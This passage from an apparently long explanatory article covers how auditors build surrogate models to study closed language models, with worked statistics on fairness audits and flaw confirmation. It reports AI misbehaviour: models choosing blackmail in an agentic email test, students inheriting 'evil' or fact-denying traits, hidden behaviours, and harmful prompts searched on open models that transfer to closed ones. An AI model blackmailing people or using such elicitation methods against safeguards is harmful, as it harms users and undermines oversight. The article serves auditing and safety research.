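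*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets the theorem as a local result about the student's first training step, which guarantees nothing definite about the thousands of steps that follow, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed chains of models, each distilled from the one before, and found a large drop at the first distillation, which is the stage that produces an auditor's surrogate, and slower losses afterwards.

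The auditor can rarely satisfy the theorem's main condition, because she can't obtain a closed model's starting weights. The exception is a product made by fine-tuning an open model. If she can find out which open model was used, she should build her surrogate on it.

### An effect that depends on training details

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning also depends on how the student trains. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

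$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, so the rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. Here $\alpha$ sets its size. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompts used in training and testing. For a Qwen teacher told to love wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves was:

| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
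|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The model's rate before any training was 8.9%. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, though the best rank depended on the animal. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, and largely disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. An auditor who trained her surrogate with one system prompt and tested it with another could get 0.9% instead of the 97.9% she would have got with the matching prompt.

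Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, the method that the theorem describes, the student did not learn the vector. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a first step in the wrong direction, so a useful step could still be too small to notice.

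I think the effect matters in practice, because an auditor with a modest budget would probably train her surrogate with LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. But it is a poor basis for an audit, because the surrogate may show no sign of a trait that the original has, depending on the LoRA rank, the prompt or the base model.

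### When one trait produces another

Even when something passes, it may not be the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how each student's preference for all 30 changed. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they averaged

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}$$

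over ten questions $q$, such as "What's your favorite color?". A teacher that liked emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. The teacher's trait gained the most in about 25% of cases, compared with 3% expected by chance. In 56% of cases, an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour, outranked it. All the students started from the same model as their teachers, which should have made transfer easier.

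With more distillation data, the student's trait matches the teacher's more specifically. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared each student with a control student trained in the same way on the outputs of a teacher without the trait. With small data sets, a teacher that liked tigers could produce a student that liked lions. The teacher's animal showed the largest gain over the control for only 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. Repeating the same examples did not have this effect, so an auditor should use new queries instead of more passes through old ones.

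The same study also tested a more worrying trait, using a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. Its students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 off-topic examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. A small pilot audit could easily have missed most of this effect.

These results mean that a flaw an auditor finds in the surrogate may be related, but not identical, to a flaw in the original. If the surrogate is oddly hostile to one profession, she should also test how the original treats related professions before dismissing the finding as a false alarm.

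A model can also acquire a preference without a teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed their favourite animals just by leaving certain numbers out of the training loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. So an auditor who filters her data may give the surrogate a quirk that the original doesn't have. Dong and colleagues guard against this by applying the same filter to the control's data.

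### What coding agents keep of their teachers' habits

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task by searching files, editing them and running tests. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares ten coding agents by their sequences of actions. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model that was trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work, so the student and teacher come from different companies.

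Oderinwale measured the distance between two agents' mixes of actions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The student was 0.25 from its teacher. Different generations within a model family were 0.52 apart on average, and two agents running the same model in different scaffolds (the software that gives an agent its tools) were 0.53 apart.

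The student also picked up its teacher's habit of running a test straight after creating a file. Claude 3.7, the teacher, did this at 9.7 times the baseline rate, and the student did it at 6.0 times. However, the student's actions were less varied overall, and even in its successful attempts it shared only about 20% of the teacher's more detailed patterns of tool use.

This evidence comes from a single pair of models. Both ran in the same scaffold, which explains some of the similarity, but most of the Claude agents also ran in that scaffold and were still about twice as far apart. The comparison also lacked an independent student, such as the same Qwen model trained without the Claude records. Habits of this kind are still promising for an auditor because they appear in ordinary text and in almost every task.

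### Surrogates built on a different base model

If the original model is closed, the auditor will usually have to build the surrogate on a model from another family. Two sets of experiments in 2026 tested whether undesirable behaviors still pass through ordinary responses when the two models come from different families.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) collected responses to 20,000 general prompts from a teacher with a known bad habit and used them to train a student from a different model family with LoRA. One teacher was a Qwen model that denied documented facts about politically sensitive events in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, about 44% of the time. A Llama model trained on its responses denied about 35% of these facts, up from about 1% before training. Only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them before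 training.

This is probably the most encouraging result for an auditor, because the surrogate revealed a flaw on a subject that her queries had not covered. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with the teacher's answers, the student's rate rose to 48%, but an auditor who had already asked the teacher those questions would not need a surrogate to see the problem. It is still unclear why the student picked up the habit without those questions. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that more general political content may be responsible.

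Other habits passed less well. Gemma 3 tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen student picked up a much milder version of this habit, even when every response with visible negative emotion was removed from its training data. Gemma 4 chose blackmail almost every time in a test where an agent reading company email learns of an affair. Its Qwen student did so at most 1% of the time, while the rate for a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron rose from about 5% to 26% after distillation. Whether an auditor found this flaw would therefore have depended on which open model she chose as the student.

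Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also found that some traits depended on the teacher more than others. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on responses from several teachers to the same 10,000 prompts. Students blackmailed more often when their teachers did, and the same was true of doubting that the year was really 2026. Their negative emotion did not depend much on the teacher. The students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often, so a surrogate's rate can underestimate or overestimate the original's.

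The pairing of teacher and student also mattered in *Imprinting* (2026), which compared students of harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers. Students picked up their teacher's attitude to harm along with skill at the task, including through on-policy distillation. The effect was consistent across three students of a Qwen teacher, but weaker and uneven across students of a Mistral teacher.

Safeguards can also be lost during distillation. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found that a surrogate of a medical model gave unsafe answers more often than both the original and the base model from which the surrogate was trained. An auditor who attributed all of those answers to the original would report some flaws that it doesn't have.

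An auditor working across model families can therefore expect to see some of the original's common habits, usually at a different strength, but should not expect rare ones that appear only when triggered. She can improve her chances by building surrogates on two or three base models. She should also train a second copy of each base model on another model's responses to the same prompts, as Conmy did with a Llama teacher. A habit that appears only in surrogates trained on the original's responses is worth testing on the original, even if just one of the base models picked it up.

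## How are surrogates used to audit language models?

Auditors of language models use surrogates for narrow jobs, such as estimating one bias from few queries, summarising how the original model makes one kind of decision, finding prompts that make it misbehave, or explaining its answers cheaply. Few audits need a surrogate that copies everything the original does. For some of these jobs, researchers skip distillation and use an open model unchanged. If the auditor can query the original, a surrogate is worth building only if it saves something, such as queries or money.

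### Estimating a bias with few queries

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much more often a lender approves one group of applicants than another. For a model $h$, this gap is

$$\mu(h)=P(h\text{ approves}\mid\text{group 1})-P(h\text{ approves}\mid\text{group 0})$$

An auditor could submit random applicants from each group to a lender's model and compare the approval rates. Estimating the difference to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, or about 10,000 for one percentage point. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies whether she can use fewer if she knows what class of model the lender uses.

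She begins with every model in that class, $H$, and after each answer discards those that would have answered differently. The models that remain form the version space:

$$V=\{h\in H: h(x_i)=h^*(x_i)\text{ for every query }x_i\}$$

where $h^*$ is the original. The smallest and largest gaps among these models are limits on the original's gap. Once the limits are no more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, she can report the midpoint, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

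For example, suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off that the regulator doesn't know. Incomes are spread evenly from £20,000 to £60,000 in one group and from £40,000 to £80,000 in the other. Depending on the cut-off, the gap in approval rates could be anything from 0 to 50 percentage points. The regulator submits an applicant with £40,000, whom the lender declines, and one with £60,000, whom it approves. Every cut-off between those incomes gives a gap of exactly 50 points, so she has found the gap with two queries without learning the exact cut-off.

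To choose each query well, she assumes that she will get the least helpful answer. The number of queries she still needs is then

$$C(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the limits are at most }2\varepsilon\text{ apart}\\ 1+\min_x\max_y C(V_{x,y}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $V_{x,y}$ is what remains of the version space if the original answers $y$ to query $x$. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method has a better worst case. Computing $C$ is intractable, even approximately, so they also give a faster randomised method that needs somewhat more queries.

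A version-space audit also protects against a company that changes its model afterwards. If a regulator has queried a random half of the applicants in one group, a company with a flexible enough model could change its answers for the other half and move the gap by up to 50 points. The estimate from a version-space audit still holds for any new model in the class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

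This depends on knowing the class. If the lender in the example also uses postcode, the regulator's two queries could give a badly wrong figure without any warning. The method also saves fewer queries as the class becomes more flexible. For linear models with $d$ features and normally distributed applicants, an audit needs roughly the smaller of $d$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. Yan and Zhang prove that, in some cases with very flexible classes, random sampling is close to the best possible method.

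In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) try to learn only a model's bias instead of the whole model. Their auditor submits two people from different groups and learns only which of them, if either, gets the better outcome. They tested this method on classifiers they had trained on COMPAS, credit and student records. After 1,000 queries, the method's error was generally much smaller than the error from direct sampling or from rebuilding the model, although rebuilding was almost exact when it identified the right model from a finite list. An ordinary interface returns a separate answer for each person, so the method seems best suited to audits in which the model's owner cooperates.

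### Does this work for language models?

*Audit Me If You Can* adapts the version space to language models that give each text a score. Its measure of bias uses AUC, which for a toxicity detector is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The bias is the difference between two groups:

$$\Delta_{\text{AUC}}=\text{AUC}_0-\text{AUC}_1$$

If the detector correctly ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one 90% of the time for comments about one group and 76% of the time for comments about another, the difference is 14 percentage points. To measure this, the auditor needs comments that people have already labelled as toxic or harmless.

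The method trains two BERT models, because nobody can list every BERT model that fits the original's answers. Training pushes both to match the original's scores to within 0.01 on every text queried so far. Within that constraint, one model maximizes the difference in AUC and the other minimizes it. The auditor takes the midpoint of the two differences as her estimate, queries the original on the 16 texts where the two models differ most, and repeats the process.

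One of the two originals was HateBERT with a planted flaw. The researchers had flipped toxicity labels in its training data, more often for comments about a marginalised group, which produced a difference of about 0.14. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Its difference between men and women was only about 0.02 to 0.045. These are the numbers of queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target:

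| Original | Target error | Random sampling within groups | Two surrogates, random queries | Two surrogates, chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| HateBERT | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the stricter target, most of the reduction in queries came from using surrogates, and choosing queries by disagreement reduced the number further. Hasan found no consistent benefit from choosing queries this way, but he was trying to copy a teacher's behaviour in general, while the queries here only had to narrow the estimate of one number.

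The HateBERT result is impressive, but the GPT-4.1-mini result is much less so. An auditor who made no queries and guessed that there was no bias would have been within 0.05 of the truth. Even an error of 0.02 is about half of the largest actual difference. With only 100 queries, the surrogate method was less accurate than random sampling, with an average error of 0.098 compared with 0.058.

The limits were also unreliable for GPT-4.1-mini. They contained the true difference in only 33% of rounds, compared with 95% for HateBERT, though they usually missed by less than 0.02. The theory assumes that the original belongs to the surrogates' class, but perhaps no BERT model scores biographies the way GPT-4.1-mini does. *Audit Me If You Can* therefore treats the limits as a rough indication of uncertainty when the surrogate and the original differ in design.

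A surrogate that only imitates the original would have needed more queries. The BERT copy of HateBERT mentioned earlier took roughly 500 to 750 to get the size of the bias right. Its scores and rankings matched HateBERT's fairly well after only a few hundred, so an auditor who stopped then would have reported the wrong amount of bias. This was also a fairly easy test, because HateBERT is a version of BERT.

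Each full run of the two-surrogate method took about four to six hours on one graphics processor. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, put the price of 50,000 queries to GPT-4o at more than $100, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that price, the 1,408 queries saved on GPT-4.1-mini would have cost about $3, probably no more than the computing time cost. The method makes more sense when the owner limits the number of queries or privacy rules restrict what the auditor can send.

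The estimate comes from the two surrogates, not directly from the original. The researchers could check it because they had the original's scores for the whole pool of texts. An outside auditor would have to check it against a random sample of those scores, and if she can collect a large enough sample, she doesn't need the surrogates.

### Summarising how a model makes one kind of decision

An auditor without a particular bias in mind can fit a readable model to a language model's verdicts, much as Tan and colleagues did with risk scores. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already in use on the freelance marketplace they examined. They invented 10,800 software developer profiles, covering every combination of selected skills, experience levels, daily rates, reputations, first names and other attributes. They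 paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini rate each of the 172,800 pairs three times, scoring the chance of hiring on a 10-point scale.

A linear regression explained 90% of the variation in the scores. The largest penalties were for too little experience and for having no history on the platform. Gender and ethnicity, which the first names signalled, had very little effect on average, as did education. But the effects of some other attributes depended on the candidate's group, which a single list of average effects would not show.

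These findings needed no separate confirmation because every combination appeared equally often, which made each average effect essentially a difference between two averages of Gemini's own scores. The regression only summarised these averages, so an imperfect fit did not make them wrong. The auditors of COMPAS could not measure effects this way because they had to use data on actual defendants, whose age, race and criminal record were all correlated.

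The 10% of variance that the regression doesn't explain could include a penalty that applies only to, say, women with little experience. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the regression's typical error was about 0.4 points. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for such penalties by comparing groups, and an auditor should do the same before reporting that a model treats groups equally.

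The design took more than 500,000 queries, far more than were needed to estimate the average effects. With a typical error of 0.4 points, about 2,000 randomly chosen pairs would be enough to estimate the effect of a two-valued attribute to within about 0.04 points. The full set is more useful for finding combinations of attributes that nobody thought to test.

Readable surrogates can also be written rules. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from language models that grade text. Their method explains individual verdicts by contrasting the possible answers in terms of readable concepts. It then groups and summarises these explanations, and checks the results, to produce an overall policy. The policies were highly faithful to the judges' decisions. But as the income-and-Northside example showed,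 a rule can match every verdict and still name the wrong feature. To test a rule that a judge rewards citations, the auditor should add and remove citations in otherwise identical answers and have the judge grade both versions.

When the auditor already suspects a feature, such paired tests are enough without a surrogate. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave language models male and female versions of matched résumés and asked for salary estimates. They tested ten combinations of a model and a role, such as an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. In all ten, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male version.

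They then varied the header (name, title and pronouns) separately from the words describing the candidate. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested this way, and a male header raised it in only four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Many audits change only the names, and such an audit would have missed much of the bias here. This may partly explain why Hoffmann and colleagues found so little effect of gender, although they also used a different model and asked for a different judgement.

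A readable surrogate can also miss influences outside the application, such as the order of the résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models that compared two résumés at a time, and found that all four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when it came second. A surrogate that received only the candidates' skills and experience could not show this effect. If stronger candidates tended to come second in the auditor's data, the surrogate would also exaggerate the importance of their qualifications. The auditor should randomise the order and include it among the surrogate's inputs.

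### Searching an open model for bad prompts

A search for prompts that cause bad behaviour usually needs many attempts, and often needs gradients or exact probabilities that a closed service doesn't provide. Researchers have therefore searched open models and then tried the results on closed ones. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, looked for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ that together maximise

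$$\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x)$$

The score $\phi$ is high when the pair shows the behaviour the auditor is looking for, such as a harmless prompt followed by a toxic completion. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, favours outputs that the model is likely to produce. The search changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements from the whole vocabulary, then calculates the exact objective for each.

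The choice of $\phi$ needs care. When Jones and colleagues used a neural toxicity classifier as $\phi$, the search found text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic. They switched to adding up a toxicity score for each token, which was harder to exploit.

They then gave GPT-3 100 short prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic comments. GPT-3 began its answer with the same token as GPT-2 for half of them and produced toxic text for 20. Confirming those 20 failures took only 100 queries. However, GPT-3 may also produce toxic text after similar prompts that nobody optimised, so an auditor would need a control set of such prompts to measure how much the search on GPT-2 had helped.

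Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model, the investigator, to write prompts that elicit a target response. They first collected responses from an open model, Llama-3.1 8B, and trained the investigator to generate a prompt that could have produced each one. They then had the investigator generate several prompts for each target response and trained it to prefer those that made the target more likely. In later rounds, they penalised strategies the investigator had already found so that it would find new ones.

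They tested an investigator trained against Llama-3.1 8B on five set-ups, using the best of 25 prompts for each of 50 harmful behaviours. They also trained a second version that had learned from synthetic conversations instead of real ones. The share of behaviours that each produced was:

| Model tested | Investigator trained on real conversations | Investigator trained on synthetic conversations |
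|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (the model searched) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the user's message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The prompts transferred very well within the Llama family and much less well to closed models from other companies. Li and colleagues ran the synthetic version because real conversations may include jailbreaks that people had written. Without those conversations, the prompts hardly worked on the closed models. Much of the transfer to closed models may therefore have come from known jailbreaks, which an auditor could try on those models directly, rather than from weaknesses they share with Llama.

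Checking the prompts on one closed model took at most 1,250 queries, which takes few resources compared with training the investigator. The automatic grader produced some false positives, so an auditor should read the responses before reporting them. The closed models in this test date from 2024, and the rates for current ones could be quite different.

Neither Jones and colleagues nor Li and colleagues first trained the open model to imitate the closed one. Angell and colleagues found that such training makes jailbreaks more likely to transfer, so an auditor who already has a distilled surrogate should probably search that instead of an unmodified open model.

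She could also have an investigator question the original directly. *AuditBench* (2026) tests this approach on models with hidden behaviours. Its investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, which it runs 16 times for each combination of target and tools. One tool lets the investigator write the beginning of the target's response, which can lead the target to write something it would otherwise avoid. Another samples what the target writes in the user's role instead of the assistant's. Because the investigator questions the original, she doesn't need to check whether its findings transfer. The surrogate is still useful for searches that need gradients or more attempts than the original's owner allows.

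### Explaining a large model with a small one

Explaining one answer can take many queries. LIME, a common method, repeatedly removes random parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear surrogate to the results. The surrogate's weights show which words mattered most. Kernel SHAP works similarly but weights the altered inputs differently. At 1,000 queries per explanation, explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o takes 50,000 queries, which Liu and colleagues priced at more than $100.

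To reduce the cost, one study ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on small open models and used the results to explain large ones. It assumed that different language models tend to behave alike, and did not distil the small models from the large ones. Because models don't always behave alike, the study first screened the small models against the original.

The screening takes up to 50 inputs on which the two models give the same answer. For each input, it compares the fidelity of the small model's explanation, $q_{\text{proxy}}$, with the fidelity of one computed from the original itself, $q_{\text{oracle}}$. Both measure how well the explanation predicts the original's output when parts of the input are missing. The small model passes if the average of

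$$d_i=q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i)-0.9\,q_{\text{oracle}}(x_i)$$

is above zero with 99% confidence. After that, each new input needs only one query to the original, to check that the two models still give the same answer.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 12 models, using tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering exam questions. The small models' explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed from the original model and cost 88% less. The saving depended on the task. For GPT-4o and LIME, the average small model made explanations about nine times cheaper for film reviews but about three times cheaper for exam questions.

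The screening can require 1,000 queries to the original model for each of up to 50 inputs, so an auditor who wants to explain only 50 decisions might save no queries. She saves queries when she has hundreds or thousands of decisions to explain, as Liu and colleagues did.

The screening has a more serious drawback for finding flaws. If a flaw changes the original's answers and the small model doesn't share it, the models disagree on the affected inputs and the screening excludes them, even though these are the answers an auditor most wants to explain. A flaw that affects how the original reaches an answer without changing it could also go unnoticed. If it affects 2% of the inputs on which the models agree, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and one or two would hardly change the average.

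Liu and colleagues confirmed that the explanations were useful on an original model by using them to decide which examples to remove from long prompts. GPT-4o performed as well with the shortened prompts. An auditor can test a single explanation similarly. If a small model's explanation suggests that the original rejected an applicant because of one phrase in her résumé, the auditor can submit the résumé to the original with and without that phrase. If the original's answers vary from run to run, the auditor will need to submit each version several times, which is still far fewer than 1,000 queries.

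## How is a suspected flaw confirmed in the original?

Submitting one résumé with and without a phrase shows whether the phrase affects how the original treats that résumé. To confirm a general flaw, the auditor needs many such pairs and must decide what will count as confirmation before she sees the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the model complies with a standard and rejects that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

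### Setting up the test

Suppose a surrogate's curves suggest that a lender penalises people from Northside. The auditor then predicts that the lender will decline some applicants with a Northside postcode whom it would approve with a postcode elsewhere, and that the reverse will happen less often. A prediction that "the model treats postcodes differently" would be too vague, because almost any result would fit it.

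Next she decides how large the effect must be. With enough queries, she could detect a difference in approval rates of a tenth of a percentage point, which may not matter to anyone. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore distinguishes a disparity that is merely detectable from one that exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. To certify a violation, the disparity's lower confidence limit must exceed the tolerance. For early warnings, the paper offers more sensitive tests that raise more false alarms. The surrogate already serves as an early warning, so the test on the original should follow the stricter rule.

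If the original is a language model, the auditor should also choose the format of the question before testing. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses several formats, including rating an application from 1 to 5, deciding yes or no, and ranking it among four. It reports that the choice of format can affect an audit's result about as much as demographic bias does. Trying every format and reporting only the worst result would therefore exaggerate the flaw.

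The auditor then builds pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature. She must be able to argue that the right decision is the same for both versions. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) builds such pairs for 3,000 decision scenarios, for example by changing "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington". It also treats a credential from MIT as interchangeable with one from "State University", which an employer might well dispute.

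Rewriting whole passages is riskier than changing one field, because a rewrite can accidentally alter the facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) rewrote complaints as if different people had written them, and had two language models check whether the facts had changed. The models flagged 98% and 99% of edits that deliberately changed the facts, but on the rewrites they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An auditor who has to rewrite text should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals herself.

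The pairs should come from applicants she did not use to fit the surrogate. She noticed Northside because it stood out among perhaps 200 postcodes, and a few postcodes will stand out by chance in any sample. If she tests the same applicants again, she may just find the same coincidence. With new applicants, her statistical correction also only has to cover the few patterns she tests on the original, even if she looked at a thousand in the surrogate.

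### How often does the answer change by itself?

Many language models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in medical decisions. They ran a model that its interface identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on the same input for each of 16 invented patients. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for whether to send a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

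Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable token each time, which should remove the randomness. It did for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. Answers from a model hosted by an outside company still differed from each other in 2.3% of comparisons.

This background noise makes the number of changed decisions a poor measure of bias. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities that the original approves the two versions of an application. The chance that the two decisions differ is

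$$p_a(1-p_b)+p_b(1-p_a)=\tfrac12\big[2p_a(1-p_a)+2p_b(1-p_b)\big]+(p_a-p_b)^2$$

The term with the factor of one half is the average rate at which the model gives different decisions on identical applications. The postcode adds only the square of its effect to this rate. Suppose a Northside postcode lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 55% to 45%. Decisions with and without that postcode will then differ 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for identical applications, so a ten-point penalty raises the rate by only one point. The direction of the differences is much more informative, since in about 60% of them the Northside application will be rejected and the other approved.

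The auditor should still measure the background rate by resubmitting some applications unchanged. She should also try an irrelevant change of the same kind, as Wallace and colleagues did with random tokens. Here she could swap one ordinary postcode for another. If the lender becomes stricter whenever the postcode doesn't match the rest of the form, the problem isn't specific to Northside.

She should run all these versions in random order, because the owner of a hosted model can update it without notice. If she ran all the Northside versions on Monday and the others on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like bias. Rerunning old inputs can help her detect such updates. When *Same Facts, Different Remedy* sent identical texts to GPT-4o-mini again, 97.2% of the decisions were the same and the average decision had not shifted.

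### A worked example with 400 pairs

Suppose the auditor takes 400 new applicants from Northside and submits each application twice, once with the real postcode and once with a postcode from elsewhere. The decision changes in 40 of the 400 pairs. In 31 of those 40, the lender declines only the application with the Northside postcode, as she predicted. In the other 9, it declines only the one with the other postcode.

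If postcode made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The exact McNemar test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend for this purpose, treats the 40 changes as coin tosses and ignores the 360 unchanged pairs. The chance of at least 31 heads is

$$p=\sum_{k=31}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{40}\approx 0.00034$$

or about 1 in 2,900. If she had not predicted the direction in advance, she would have to double this to 0.0007. The number of changed pairs matters more than the total. With only four changes, even a unanimous result would give a doubled figure of 0.125, so the test could not confirm anything.

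The p-value doesn't measure the size of the penalty. The approval rate is lower with the Northside postcode by $(31-9)/400$, or 5.5 percentage points. With $b=31$, $c=9$ and $n=400$, the standard error of this difference is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{40-\frac{22^2}{400}}\approx 0.0156$$

The one-sided 95% lower limit is therefore $5.5-1.645\times1.56$, or about 2.9 points. This confirms a violation if she set the tolerance at 2 points. With a tolerance of 4, she has shown that the lender penalises Northside, but not that the penalty exceeds her tolerance.

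Counting changed decisions alone would have been much less convincing, because if 9% of decisions change when she resubmits identical applications, a rate of 10% is not unusual.

Now suppose she tested 20 suspected flaws, including Northside. If none were real and the tests were independent, she would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Northside's p-value becomes 0.0068, which is still below 0.05.

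Bonferroni's correction is strict, and an auditor with many real flaws to report may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Tang and colleagues use when auditing several groups. It limits the expected share of false findings among those she reports. She sorts her $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05$$

She then reports the first $k$ flaws. With five p-values of 0.00034, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, she would report four flaws, while Bonferroni's correction would leave only the one with the smallest p-value.

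If the 40 changes had split 22 to 18, she could not have concluded that the lender ignores postcode. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) recommends calling such a result inconclusive. If a tenth of decisions change, 400 pairs give her about an 80% chance of detecting a four-point penalty at the 5% level, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a two-point one. To detect the smaller penalty reliably, she would need more pairs, or scores instead of decisions.

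### How many confirmed flaws are real?

Even a well-designed test produces some false confirmations, and their share depends on how good the candidates were. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidate flaws that the original really has. If the test confirms a real flaw with probability $w$ and a false one with probability $\alpha$, the share of confirmed flaws that are real is

$$\frac{\pi w}{\pi w+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

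Suppose $w$ is 80% and $\alpha$ is 5%, and the auditor tests 1,000 candidates without correcting for their number:

| Real flaws among 1,000 candidates | Real flaws confirmed | False ones confirmed | Share of confirmed flaws that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The test is the same in every row. A surrogate that closely imitates the original makes confirmation more trustworthy because it provides better candidates to test. An auditor who tests every odd feature of a poor surrogate may end up with mostly false confirmations.

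She can fix much of this by testing the confirmed flaws again on new applicants. In the middle row, a second test would keep about 64 of the 80 real flaws and only 2 of the 45 false ones, so 97% of the remaining flaws would be real. She would also lose about 16 real ones.

### A blinded audit of 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang's November 2026 audit of stroke models shows how well suspected flaws hold up when checked in the original model. They trained four kinds of model on the earlier patients in the International Stroke Trial, a public database of 19,435 patients from 36 countries: a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model built from small steps), boosted decision trees and a neural network. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months, which made eight clean models.

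They then made three flawed copies of each clean model. One underestimated the risk for a subgroup, one reversed the effect of a risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients, and the flaw lowered their log-odds by 1, enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. The jumps raised or lowered the log-odds by 1.

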